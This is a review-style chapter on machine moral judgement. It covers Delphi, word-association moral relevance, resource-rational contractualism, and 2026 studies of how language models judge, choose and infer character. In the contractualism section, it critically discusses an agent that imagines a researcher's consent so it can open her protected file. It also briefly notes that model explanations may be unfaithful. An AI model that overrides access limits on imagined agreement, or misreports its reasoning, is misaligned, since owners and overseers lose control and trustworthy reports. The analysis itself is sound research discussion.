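Researchers can train a model on what people say is right or wrong instead of writing formulas. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt, a language model called Delphi that first appeared as an online demonstration in 2021. It was trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Given a short description, Delphi returns a verdict such as "it's rude", so it covers only moral judgement, not moral choice or inference.

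Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Its verdicts therefore depend on the agent's purpose, as in the path model of blame. But the description states the purpose, so Delphi doesn't have to infer it.

Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for learning from examples. Rules conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, and a short list of principles rarely specifies which should take priority. Collecting many people's views also reduces the influence of the researchers' own. They trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could find the principles behind people's moral judgements by analysing their verdicts on many cases.

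On new examples from the same collection, Delphi matched people's verdicts 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training isn't enough and that machines need explicit moral teaching. The comparison only partly supports this, because Delphi was trained on the same kinds of question, while GPT-4 was given no examples. An older model, GPT-3, improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when given examples, so part of the gap probably comes from unfamiliarity with the format. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

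The figures also measure agreement with a particular group, mostly educated white Americans doing paid online work. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi has pervasive biases and that its judgements take little account of other cultures. Rawls later argued that general principles and people's verdicts should each be used to correct the other, and Jiang and colleagues recommend a similar combination for machines.

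### Finding out what people moralise

Ramezani and Xu (2024), in *Moral Association Graph*, use a much simpler method, which requires no training. It relies on a word game in which people see a word and say what comes to mind. The score for a word is the proportion of responses that appear in a dictionary of 1,705 moral terms:

Moral relevance = moral responses / all responses

If 20 out of 100 responses to "cigarette" are words like "bad" and "killer", its score is 0.2. Ramezani and Xu call this "moral inference", but the score measures whether people see something as a moral matter at all, not anyone's character. Seeing something as a moral matter is the first of James Rest's four steps towards moral behaviour.

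The scores predicted which issues people in several countries treat as moral, and did so better than every rival except GPT-4. For short texts, the method averages the scores of the words. The resulting correlations with human labels were modest but higher than GPT-4's:

| Texts | Moral Association Graph | Older word-based method | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Tweets | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
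| Short statements of norms | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The method requires few resources, and anyone can trace a score to the responses that produced it. The responses for cigarettes include words about disease and disgust, two concerns that psychologists had already linked to the moralisation of smoking. Repeating the word game also shows how moral associations change over time. In a Spanish-language version, words connected with the pandemic gained stronger moral associations after 2020 than unrelated words did.

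But the method cannot determine whether an action is right or wrong. A word can score highly whether people admire or condemn what it describes, and averaging ignores word order, so "killing a bear to save a child" gets the same score as "killing a child to save a bear". An agent could use the method to recognise when to stop and consider a moral question, but it would need something else to answer it.

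### Approximating an agreement

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose a way to combine several of these methods. They take the theory that people settle moral questions by approximating an agreement among everyone affected, and apply it to machines. An agent could negotiate with those people, simulate the negotiation, or reuse the result of an earlier one. On this view, training on verdicts stores precedents, and a utilitarian reward stores an agreement about how much each person's welfare counts. The agent would use the same imagined agreement to choose its own actions and to judge whether someone else's were acceptable.

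The agent should choose the method with the highest net benefit:

Net benefit = expected product of everyone's gains − cost of the method

Suppose an agent needs a protected file from a researcher it can't contact. It can follow the rule against opening other people's files or simulate a negotiation. The value of each option is the product of the two sides' gains, minus 0.1 for checking the rule or 1 for simulating. Following the rule gives each side a gain of 1, so it is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Simulation would lead to the same answer as the rule in an ordinary case, but in an unusual one it would find an arrangement with gains of 3 and 2, whose product is 6. If the chance that the case is unusual is p, simulation is worth (1 − p) + 6p − 1 = 5p on average, so the agent should simulate when p is above 18%.

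A technical problem with the formula is that its results depend on the units used to measure each person's gains. In ordinary bargaining theory, these units don't affect which arrangement has the highest product, but they matter once a computing cost is subtracted. If the agent measured one person's gains in pence instead of pounds, the product would be a hundred times larger and almost any amount of thinking would seem worthwhile. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one possible version, but any replacement will need a common scale for people's gains and computing costs.

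They tested the general idea by giving four language models 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In half of them, breaking a rule would benefit everyone affected. The models received one of four instructions: simply decide, apply the rules, simulate a negotiation, or first decide which of these two methods suits the case. Applying the rules used little text but often gave the wrong answer in the hard cases. Simulating a negotiation was almost always right but used the most text. Letting the model pick a method used an intermediate amount of text and was still fairly accurate, with the clearest benefit for the smallest model.

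These results show that instructions can change how much effort a model puts in, but not that simulated bargaining leads to better moral decisions. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, based on what a bargain would produce, so the models that simulated a bargain were using the method that defined success. Comparing the models' answers with the views of the people affected would be a fairer test.

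The most persuasive argument for the proposal is that if an agent understands why a rule exists, it can recognise exceptions that the rule's writers didn't have in mind. A town may ban noise after 10 pm, but if every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, enforcing the ban helps nobody. The agent could also refuse to help its user at other people's expense, since those people wouldn't agree to that.

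The neighbours in this example have actually consented, but the researcher with the protected file has not, and an agent that wants the file has a reason to imagine that she would. Levine and colleagues include real negotiation among the available methods and ask when an agent should go back to people for their views. This question matters because a wrongly imagined agreement could do more damage than a rule followed too strictly.

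### Copying people's mistakes

All of these designs take something from people except the moral rewards, whose values come from the designer:

| Design | What it supplies | What it takes from people |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' model | Inference about values | Judgements of what a car should do |
| SEP-net | Judgement | Judgements about jumping queues |
| Moral reward | Choice | Nothing directly |
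| Delphi | Judgement | Verdicts on everyday acts |
| Moral Association Graph | Moral relevance | Word associations |
| Resource-rational contractualism | A link between judgement and choice | Ways of reaching agreement |

A machine that learns from people may also learn their mistakes. Delphi's biases are one example. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that language models also share people's bias towards blaming driverless cars. Kanwal and colleagues argue that there is a more fundamental problem than prejudice, because a machine that imitates people also reproduces the effects of their limited time and attention, even though it may not have the same limits. They would rather build machines that consider more people and look further ahead as their computing power grows.

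One reply is that a machine has to predict human judgements even if it doesn't adopt them. A robot that can't predict which kinds of queue-jumping people resent will annoy them, however good its own values are. A car designer who knows that people blame driverless cars too readily can plan for this without building the bias into the car. Awad and colleagues similarly describe their work as a study of what people think is right, not of what is right.

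This is a good reason to give machines a model of human judgement, but not to make human approval their goal. If a machine picks the act it predicts people will condemn least, people's mistakes will affect its choices. Some designs make these mistakes easier to correct. If the Moral Machine weights showed that visitors valued people of high social status more, a designer could set that weight to zero and keep the others. Delphi's biases are harder to remove because they are spread across 11 billion parameters. Moral rewards avoid the crowd's mistakes but can introduce the designer's, such as a utilitarian reward that lets defectors exploit the agent.

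Calling a judgement a mistake also requires a standard, which more computing power won't provide. Any standard that people could accept would probably have to draw on their judgements. Rawls's later method seems more promising than copying verdicts or ignoring them, because it lets people correct some of their judgements in the light of others.

Designers must also decide whether a machine should learn from people's choices or from their moral judgements. If people will harm strangers for less money than they think acceptable when others do it, as the shock experiments suggest, a machine trained on their choices would harm others for less money than one trained on their judgements. Most of the designs here learn from judgements, which seems better if people often fall short of their own standards.

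A machine that has learned to judge well may still not act on its judgements. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that language-model agents often fail to behave morally when doing so lowers their payoff, even when the situation is described in moral terms. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that such agents aren't yet consistent enough to follow any set of values reliably.

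## Do language models judge and choose consistently?

Delphi and the other purpose-built systems mostly perform one moral task each. A general-purpose language model such as GPT or Claude will try all three when asked, saying whether an act was wrong, what it would do itself and how it assesses the person involved. Researchers can therefore ask whether a model's judgements of what is wrong predict its choices, as they can with a person.

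Language models can be compared with people only loosely here. In the studies below, a model's "choice" is a line of text with no consequences, so it is more like a person's answer to "what would you do?" than like what the person actually does. A model also has no use for money, so it lacks the usual temptation to break its own standards. The newest models tested date from spring 2026, and their developers have since released newer ones.

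### From responsibility to a kidney

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) follows language models step by step from a judgement about a patient to a decision about treatment. It uses stories and human answers from Chan and colleagues (2024). In the stories, Patients A and B both need a kidney, but only one is available, and whoever misses out will probably die within a year. The patients are alike except that Patient B drinks heavily, abuses drugs, smokes or eats badly.

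The researchers tested twelve models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3. They ran seven both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, for a total of 19 configurations.

In the first experiment, the kidney has already gone to Patient A because of Patient B's habit. The models rated Patient B's responsibility for three things, from 1 (definitely not responsible) to 5 (definitely responsible):

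| Responsibility for | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The organ failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

The models with reasoning did not differ significantly from people on any of the three. Models and people also responded similarly when Patient B had given up the habit after the diagnosis. Ratings of responsibility for the habit hardly changed, but ratings of responsibility for missing out on the kidney fell by 0.79 among people and 0.89 among models.

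In every case in the second experiment, Patient B had given up the habit and had the same prospects as Patient A, and the models had to say who should get the kidney. Among people, 67.6% chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B, and the rest preferred to decide at random. The models chose to decide at random in 82.6% of trials. They chose Patient A 9.4% of the time with reasoning and 24.7% without it.

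Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models largely agree with people about responsibility but refuse to act on it. The averages from the second experiment don't quite show this, because the models held Patient B much less responsible for the kidney failure than people did (3.89 compared with 5.17 on a seven-point scale). But those averages combine three versions of the story. In one, the patients knew that the habit could damage their kidneys. In another, they didn't know but could easily have found out. In the third, they didn't know and had no easy way to find out. People answered much the same way each time, but the models did not:

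| | People, all versions | Models, patient knew | Models, patient could not easily know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the habit (1–7) | 5.95 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| Responsible for the kidney failure (1–7) | 5.17 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| Own fault for not getting the kidney (1–7) | 4.84 | 3.82 | 1.45 |
| Unfair to decide by the habit (1–7) | 3.90 | 5.30 | 6.21 |
| Kidney goes to Patient A | 67.6% | 24.2% | 7.5% |

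The comparison is clearest in the version where the patient knew the risk. The models held Patient B about as responsible for the illness as people did, but they were less willing than people to say that losing the kidney was Patient B's own fault, and far less willing to give the kidney to Patient A. The models therefore differed from people on whether someone who causes their own illness deserves to lose out because of it.

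The models' judgements were still somewhat related to their choices. When the patient could not easily have known the risk, ratings of responsibility fell sharply and the share of kidneys going to Patient A fell by two thirds. Models were almost as lenient when a person or an AI agent had wrongly told the patient that the habit was safe.

People took surprisingly little account of what the patient knew, given that belief was the largest influence on blame in Cushman's stories. Perhaps they doubted that anyone could smoke or drink heavily without realising that it was unhealthy, whatever it did to the kidneys. The models may have relied more on the facts given in the story.

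### A different principle or a trained reflex?

Models might choose at random because developers train them to avoid anything that looks like discrimination, or because the phrase "decide randomly" sounds safe. Hosseini and colleagues tested the second possibility on five of the models by relabelling the third option. The models chose it in 79% of trials when it read "decide randomly", 74% when it read "flip a coin" and 59% when it read "decline to choose". The rate of random choice across all 19 configurations also fell, from 83% to 64%, when the researchers put each question in a separate conversation, without the earlier stories and answers.

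The preference persists when the wording changes, but part of its strength comes from the format. It also depends on how the patients differ. The paper discusses an earlier study, Dickerson and colleagues (2025), in which models rarely flipped a coin between patients who differed in age, number of dependents or general health. Models seem willing to choose between patients, but not on the basis of blame alone.

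The researchers also examined the explanations that five model configurations gave for 450 decisions. In 279 of these decisions, the model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random. In 97% of those cases, the explanation acknowledged the patient's responsibility and then appealed to fairness. This suggests that the models did not simply overlook responsibility, although a program sorted the explanations mainly by keyword, and a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer.

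Reasoning raised the models' ratings of responsibility for the organ failure and for missing out on the kidney. It also raised the rate of random choice from 81.5% to 88.0%, which the researchers take as a sign that reasoning widens the gap. But DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini account for most of that increase. The other five models chose Patient A in 5% of trials or fewer with or without reasoning, so they had almost no room to change.

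The models judged it unfair to decide by the habit and mostly did not decide by it, so none of this amounts to hypocrisy. Someone can blame a drunk driver for a crash and still think that the ambulance crew should treat her in the usual order. In Malle's terms, the models' choices match their norm judgements, and only their ratings of responsibility would favour the opposite choice. The models' answers differ from most people's on whether blame should affect medical care, and people themselves disagree about it.

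Hosseini and colleagues distinguish their result from the value-action gap, in which a model's stated values differ from its choices in particular scenarios. The papers they cite for that gap include Shen, Clark and Mitra's *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) and Hosseini and Khanna's *Distributive fairness in large language models* (2026). A value-action gap is closer to hypocrisy than their result is, because the model's choices contradict its stated values. The gap could also arise because the questions about values are general and the questions about choices are specific. The same mismatch helps to explain why people's general values predict their behaviour poorly.

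### One choice or many

Models can also answer the same dilemma differently when the format of the decision changes. Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, adapted an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) in which people could keep money or spend it to reduce the electric shocks given to someone else. The experiment resembles the shock task, but people decide how much to spend instead of choosing one option from each pair.

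The researchers wrote five versions. Two describe the situation and ask once, "What would you choose to do?" The other three ask on every trial how much the model will spend. In the last of these, the model also reads a description of how the other person's hand moved after each shock. The table shows how much money some of the models kept:

| Model | One question | Repeated choices | Repeated choices with reactions |
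|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | £0.00 | £8.14 | £3.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | £0.00 | £7.65 | £6.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | £0.00 | £13.23 | £12.40 |
| Qwen-Max | £0.00 | £0.00 | £0.00 |
| Average of all 11 | £0.36 | £7.28 | £4.86 |

Most models gave up everything when they answered a single question, but kept a substantial sum when they decided trial by trial. GPT-4o's single answer was a poor predictor of its later choices. Adding detail to the single-question story made almost no difference. Making the repeated version more lifelike also had almost no effect when the other person's reactions were not described.

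The researchers attribute the change to the decision format, but the kind of answer requested also changed. The single question asks what the model would do, which encourages it to state a principle. The repeated question asks for an amount, which may encourage a compromise. In one of the repeated versions, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B kept exactly £10.00 in every run, which looks more like a default answer than the result of weighing money against pain each time. Asking for an amount only once would separate the two explanations.

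The comparison with people is less secure. Zhang, Yu and Liu report that people kept more money as the repeated task became more real, whereas models kept least when they read about the other person's reactions. They suggest that models respond to words associated with harm. However, in their introduction they say the opposite about people, that they kept less when the pain was real. The people also saw a real person in a laboratory, while the models read text, so a difference in their choices would not show that the underlying processes differ.

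One of the models, Centaur, was trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. It kept £4.75 in the simplest repeated version and £1.27 when it read about reactions, so it moved in the same direction as most of the other models. The remaining models were Llama 3.1 (in two sizes), Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5-72B. All eleven models were old by the time the paper appeared in August 2026, and none was from that year.

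### Judging a person by two acts

Moral inference concerns people rather than single acts, and a person has usually done more than one thing. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether a model's judgement of a person follows from its judgements of that person's acts. It covers ten models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5, Qwen3.5-Flash and Qwen3-Max.

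Each model first compared pairs of people, each described by a single act, and chose the morally better one. The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and beating a strong opponent raises it more. This gave each of the 229 acts a score. The models then compared people who had each done two of those acts, which produced ratings for 160 such people.

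If a model rates a person by adding up their acts, the sum of the two act ratings should predict the person's rating. On average, the sum explained 73% of the variation, and the exceptions followed a pattern. The researchers compared two kinds of people. The first kind combined an extreme virtue, such as running into a burning building to save a stranger, with a minor wrong, such as punching a friend during an argument. The second kind had two minor virtues, such as returning a lost wallet.

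The two groups had almost the same average sum (2,119 and 2,120), but every model rated the first group higher, by an average of 35 points. On the usual chess rating scale, a 35-point lead gives a player about a 55% chance of winning, so the effect is modest. The effect remained when the researchers allowed for a curved relationship between the sums and the ratings, and when they replaced their labels for how extreme each act was with labels from human volunteers.

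Twenty-five people answered ten of the comparisons given to the models. When one person's acts were clearly better, 91% of their answers matched the models' preference. When the choice was between a flawed hero and someone mildly good, only 62% of answers favoured the hero, with an uncertainty range that includes 50%. All ten models favoured the hero every time. Models therefore agree with one another more than people do, which would matter if many people took moral advice from models.

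The experiment cannot distinguish adding from averaging, because every profile listed exactly two acts. Under adding, each extra good deed would make a person look better, while under averaging, a minor good deed such as returning a wallet would make a hero look worse. Testing profiles of different lengths would show which rule the models follow.

These judgements of character involve less inference than the shock experiments on good and bad agents, because the models made no predictions and had no beliefs to revise. Their conclusions about a person also didn't affect how they treated that person. The kidney study comes closer to linking judgement to treatment, because facts about what a patient knew changed both the ratings of responsibility and the allocation. Neither study shows whether a model that learns someone is selfish will then blame that person more, trust them less or become more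 selfish itself.

### What added context changes

A model can still be consistent if it changes its answer when the facts change, so researchers have to decide which details ought to matter. Haas and colleagues (2026) called for research on the range of moral and non-moral factors that moral decisions depend on. In response, Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, varied details known to affect people's moral judgments.

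Each dilemma set a rule against a reason to break it. In one, the only way to save hostages from a gang is to kill its leader. The researchers added one of three details to such stories: what breaking the rule would achieve, a vivid description of suffering, or a close relationship, so that the hostages became "your family". The models then chose whether to act or refuse, which this report calls moral choice, although the paper calls it judgement. The researchers averaged each model's answers over three ways of asking and both orders of the options to remove the effect of wording.

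The paper, from March, covers 22 models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Nearly all became more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. The models that had followed the rules most strictly in the original stories shifted about as much as the others. So a model's answer to a bare dilemma is a poor guide to how much that answer will change when someone adds a sympathetic detail.

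In a survey of 132 people, the same kinds of detail also increased willingness to break rules. A close relationship had the largest effect on people (12 points), followed by vivid suffering (11) and stated consequences (8), whereas stated consequences had the largest effect on most models. GPT-4o mini matched people's answers to the original stories better than the other models the researchers single out, but the shifts in its answers correlated with the shifts in people's at only 0.28 to 0.50. An older model, OpenHermes 2.5, matched few of people's original answers but shifted more like people did when the stories described suffering. The survey covered only 20 stories, so these correlations are imprecise.

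### What added emotion changes

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (April 2026), Saim and Jiang asked seven models to rate everyday acts from 1 (a clear violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy), and changed only the narrator's feelings. For example, the models rated buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, first with no emotion stated, then with "Feeling joy" at the start, and then with "Feeling remorse".

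Across 4,678 contested acts, positive emotions usually raised the ratings and negative ones usually lowered them, but the size of the effect varied greatly:

| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
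| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |

Saim and Jiang treat these shifts as a weakness, because the act is the same each time. In a second set of stories, with agreed answers about which claims were reasonable, adding an emotion sometimes made a model prefer the unreasonable claims. Negative emotions had this effect in 20% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B but only 3% for GPT-5.1.

However, some of the shifts look more like inference about the narrator than confusion. Remorse raised ratings despite being a negative emotion, and relief tended to lower them despite being a positive one. People who feel remorse have recognised that they may have done wrong, while relief can suggest that someone expected trouble. On the person-centred view of judgement, a judge should use such clues to character. An effect that depended only on whether a word was pleasant, as Qwen3-8B's largely did, would be harder to defend.

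The paper also reports that people don't show these shifts, but it bases this on only four volunteers, who rated 100 acts. Their average rating rose slightly with both kinds of emotion. For negative emotions, the individual changes ranged from −0.26 to +0.85, which is too much variation among four people to establish what people in general do.

### Moral categories inside the models

If a model's judgements, choices and inferences all depend on the same internal representations, changing those representations should change all three. Researchers can test this in models whose internals they can access, and they can intervene far more precisely than in a brain.

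In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in seven models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. They examined two versions of each model, one trained only to predict text and one trained further to follow instructions.

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for stories about one moral foundation, such as care, and subtracted the average for other stories. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that stands for care. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as about care lay further along that direction than other posts.

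All five moral foundations had separate directions in every model trained only to predict text. Moral categories therefore seem to form before developers teach a model how to behave, and later training strengthened some and weakened others. However, the separation was sometimes slight. The only lower bound the paper gives for all the scores is 0.55, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers see the separate directions as support for moral foundations theory over the view that morality is all about harm. But the posts in each category also differ in topic, so the directions may partly reflect topic, a problem that also arises when decoding these categories from brain scans.

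The researchers then added a foundation's direction to a model's activity while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers changed steadily with the strength of the added direction. This is causal evidence that the directions affect questionnaire answers, but endorsing "caring for others matters" is different from judging an act or making a choice. Sauter and Schirmer used a similar technique to make a model's answers to dilemmas more or less sensitive to context, so the method can also affect choices.

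### Separating the explanations

A mismatch between what a model condemns and what it chooses could have three causes. The model may use separate but stable processes for the two. It may have no stable process. Or its responses may be stable for any given prompt but change when the prompt is reworded.

The second explanation looks weak as a general account. In the kidney study, a typical model gave its most common rating in 63% to 84% of repeated trials, depending on the question. Different companies' models also agreed closely about people who had done two things. The results on money and pain fit the idea that models are sensitive to wording, since the question changed along with the format. The kidney results fit a stable rule that models apply when allocating kidneys but not when rating responsibility, although the drop from 83% to 64% shows that format matters in that study too.

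The shock task would allow a sharper test, because it can measure choice and blame in the same units. A model would choose between offers of money and shocks, and in separate conversations it would blame someone else for accepting the same offers. Researchers would estimate its price per shock from each, using many rewordings and repeating every prompt:

| Explanation | Same prompt repeated | Same task reworded | Blaming instead of choosing |
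|---|---|---|---|
| One shared process | Same price | Same price | Same price |
| Separate stable processes | Same price | Same price | A steady gap |
| Sensitivity to wording | Same price | Different prices | No larger gap than between rewordings |
| No stable process | Scattered prices | Scattered prices | No steady gap |

The conversations would have to be separate because a model may match its answers to earlier ones in the same conversation. The money would also need to stand for something the model has a reason to pursue, such as its score on an assigned task. Otherwise, a model could look principled only because it loses nothing by refusing.

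To test inference as well, researchers could show the model a selfish agent's choices, have it predict the next ones, and then measure both prices again. They could also strengthen the model's internal direction for care. If its choices, its blame and its predictions about an unfamiliar agent all shifted by the same amount, that would be good evidence of a shared representation. If only its blame shifted, the model would have at least partly separate ways of judging and choosing, even if its judgements and choices had agreed before.
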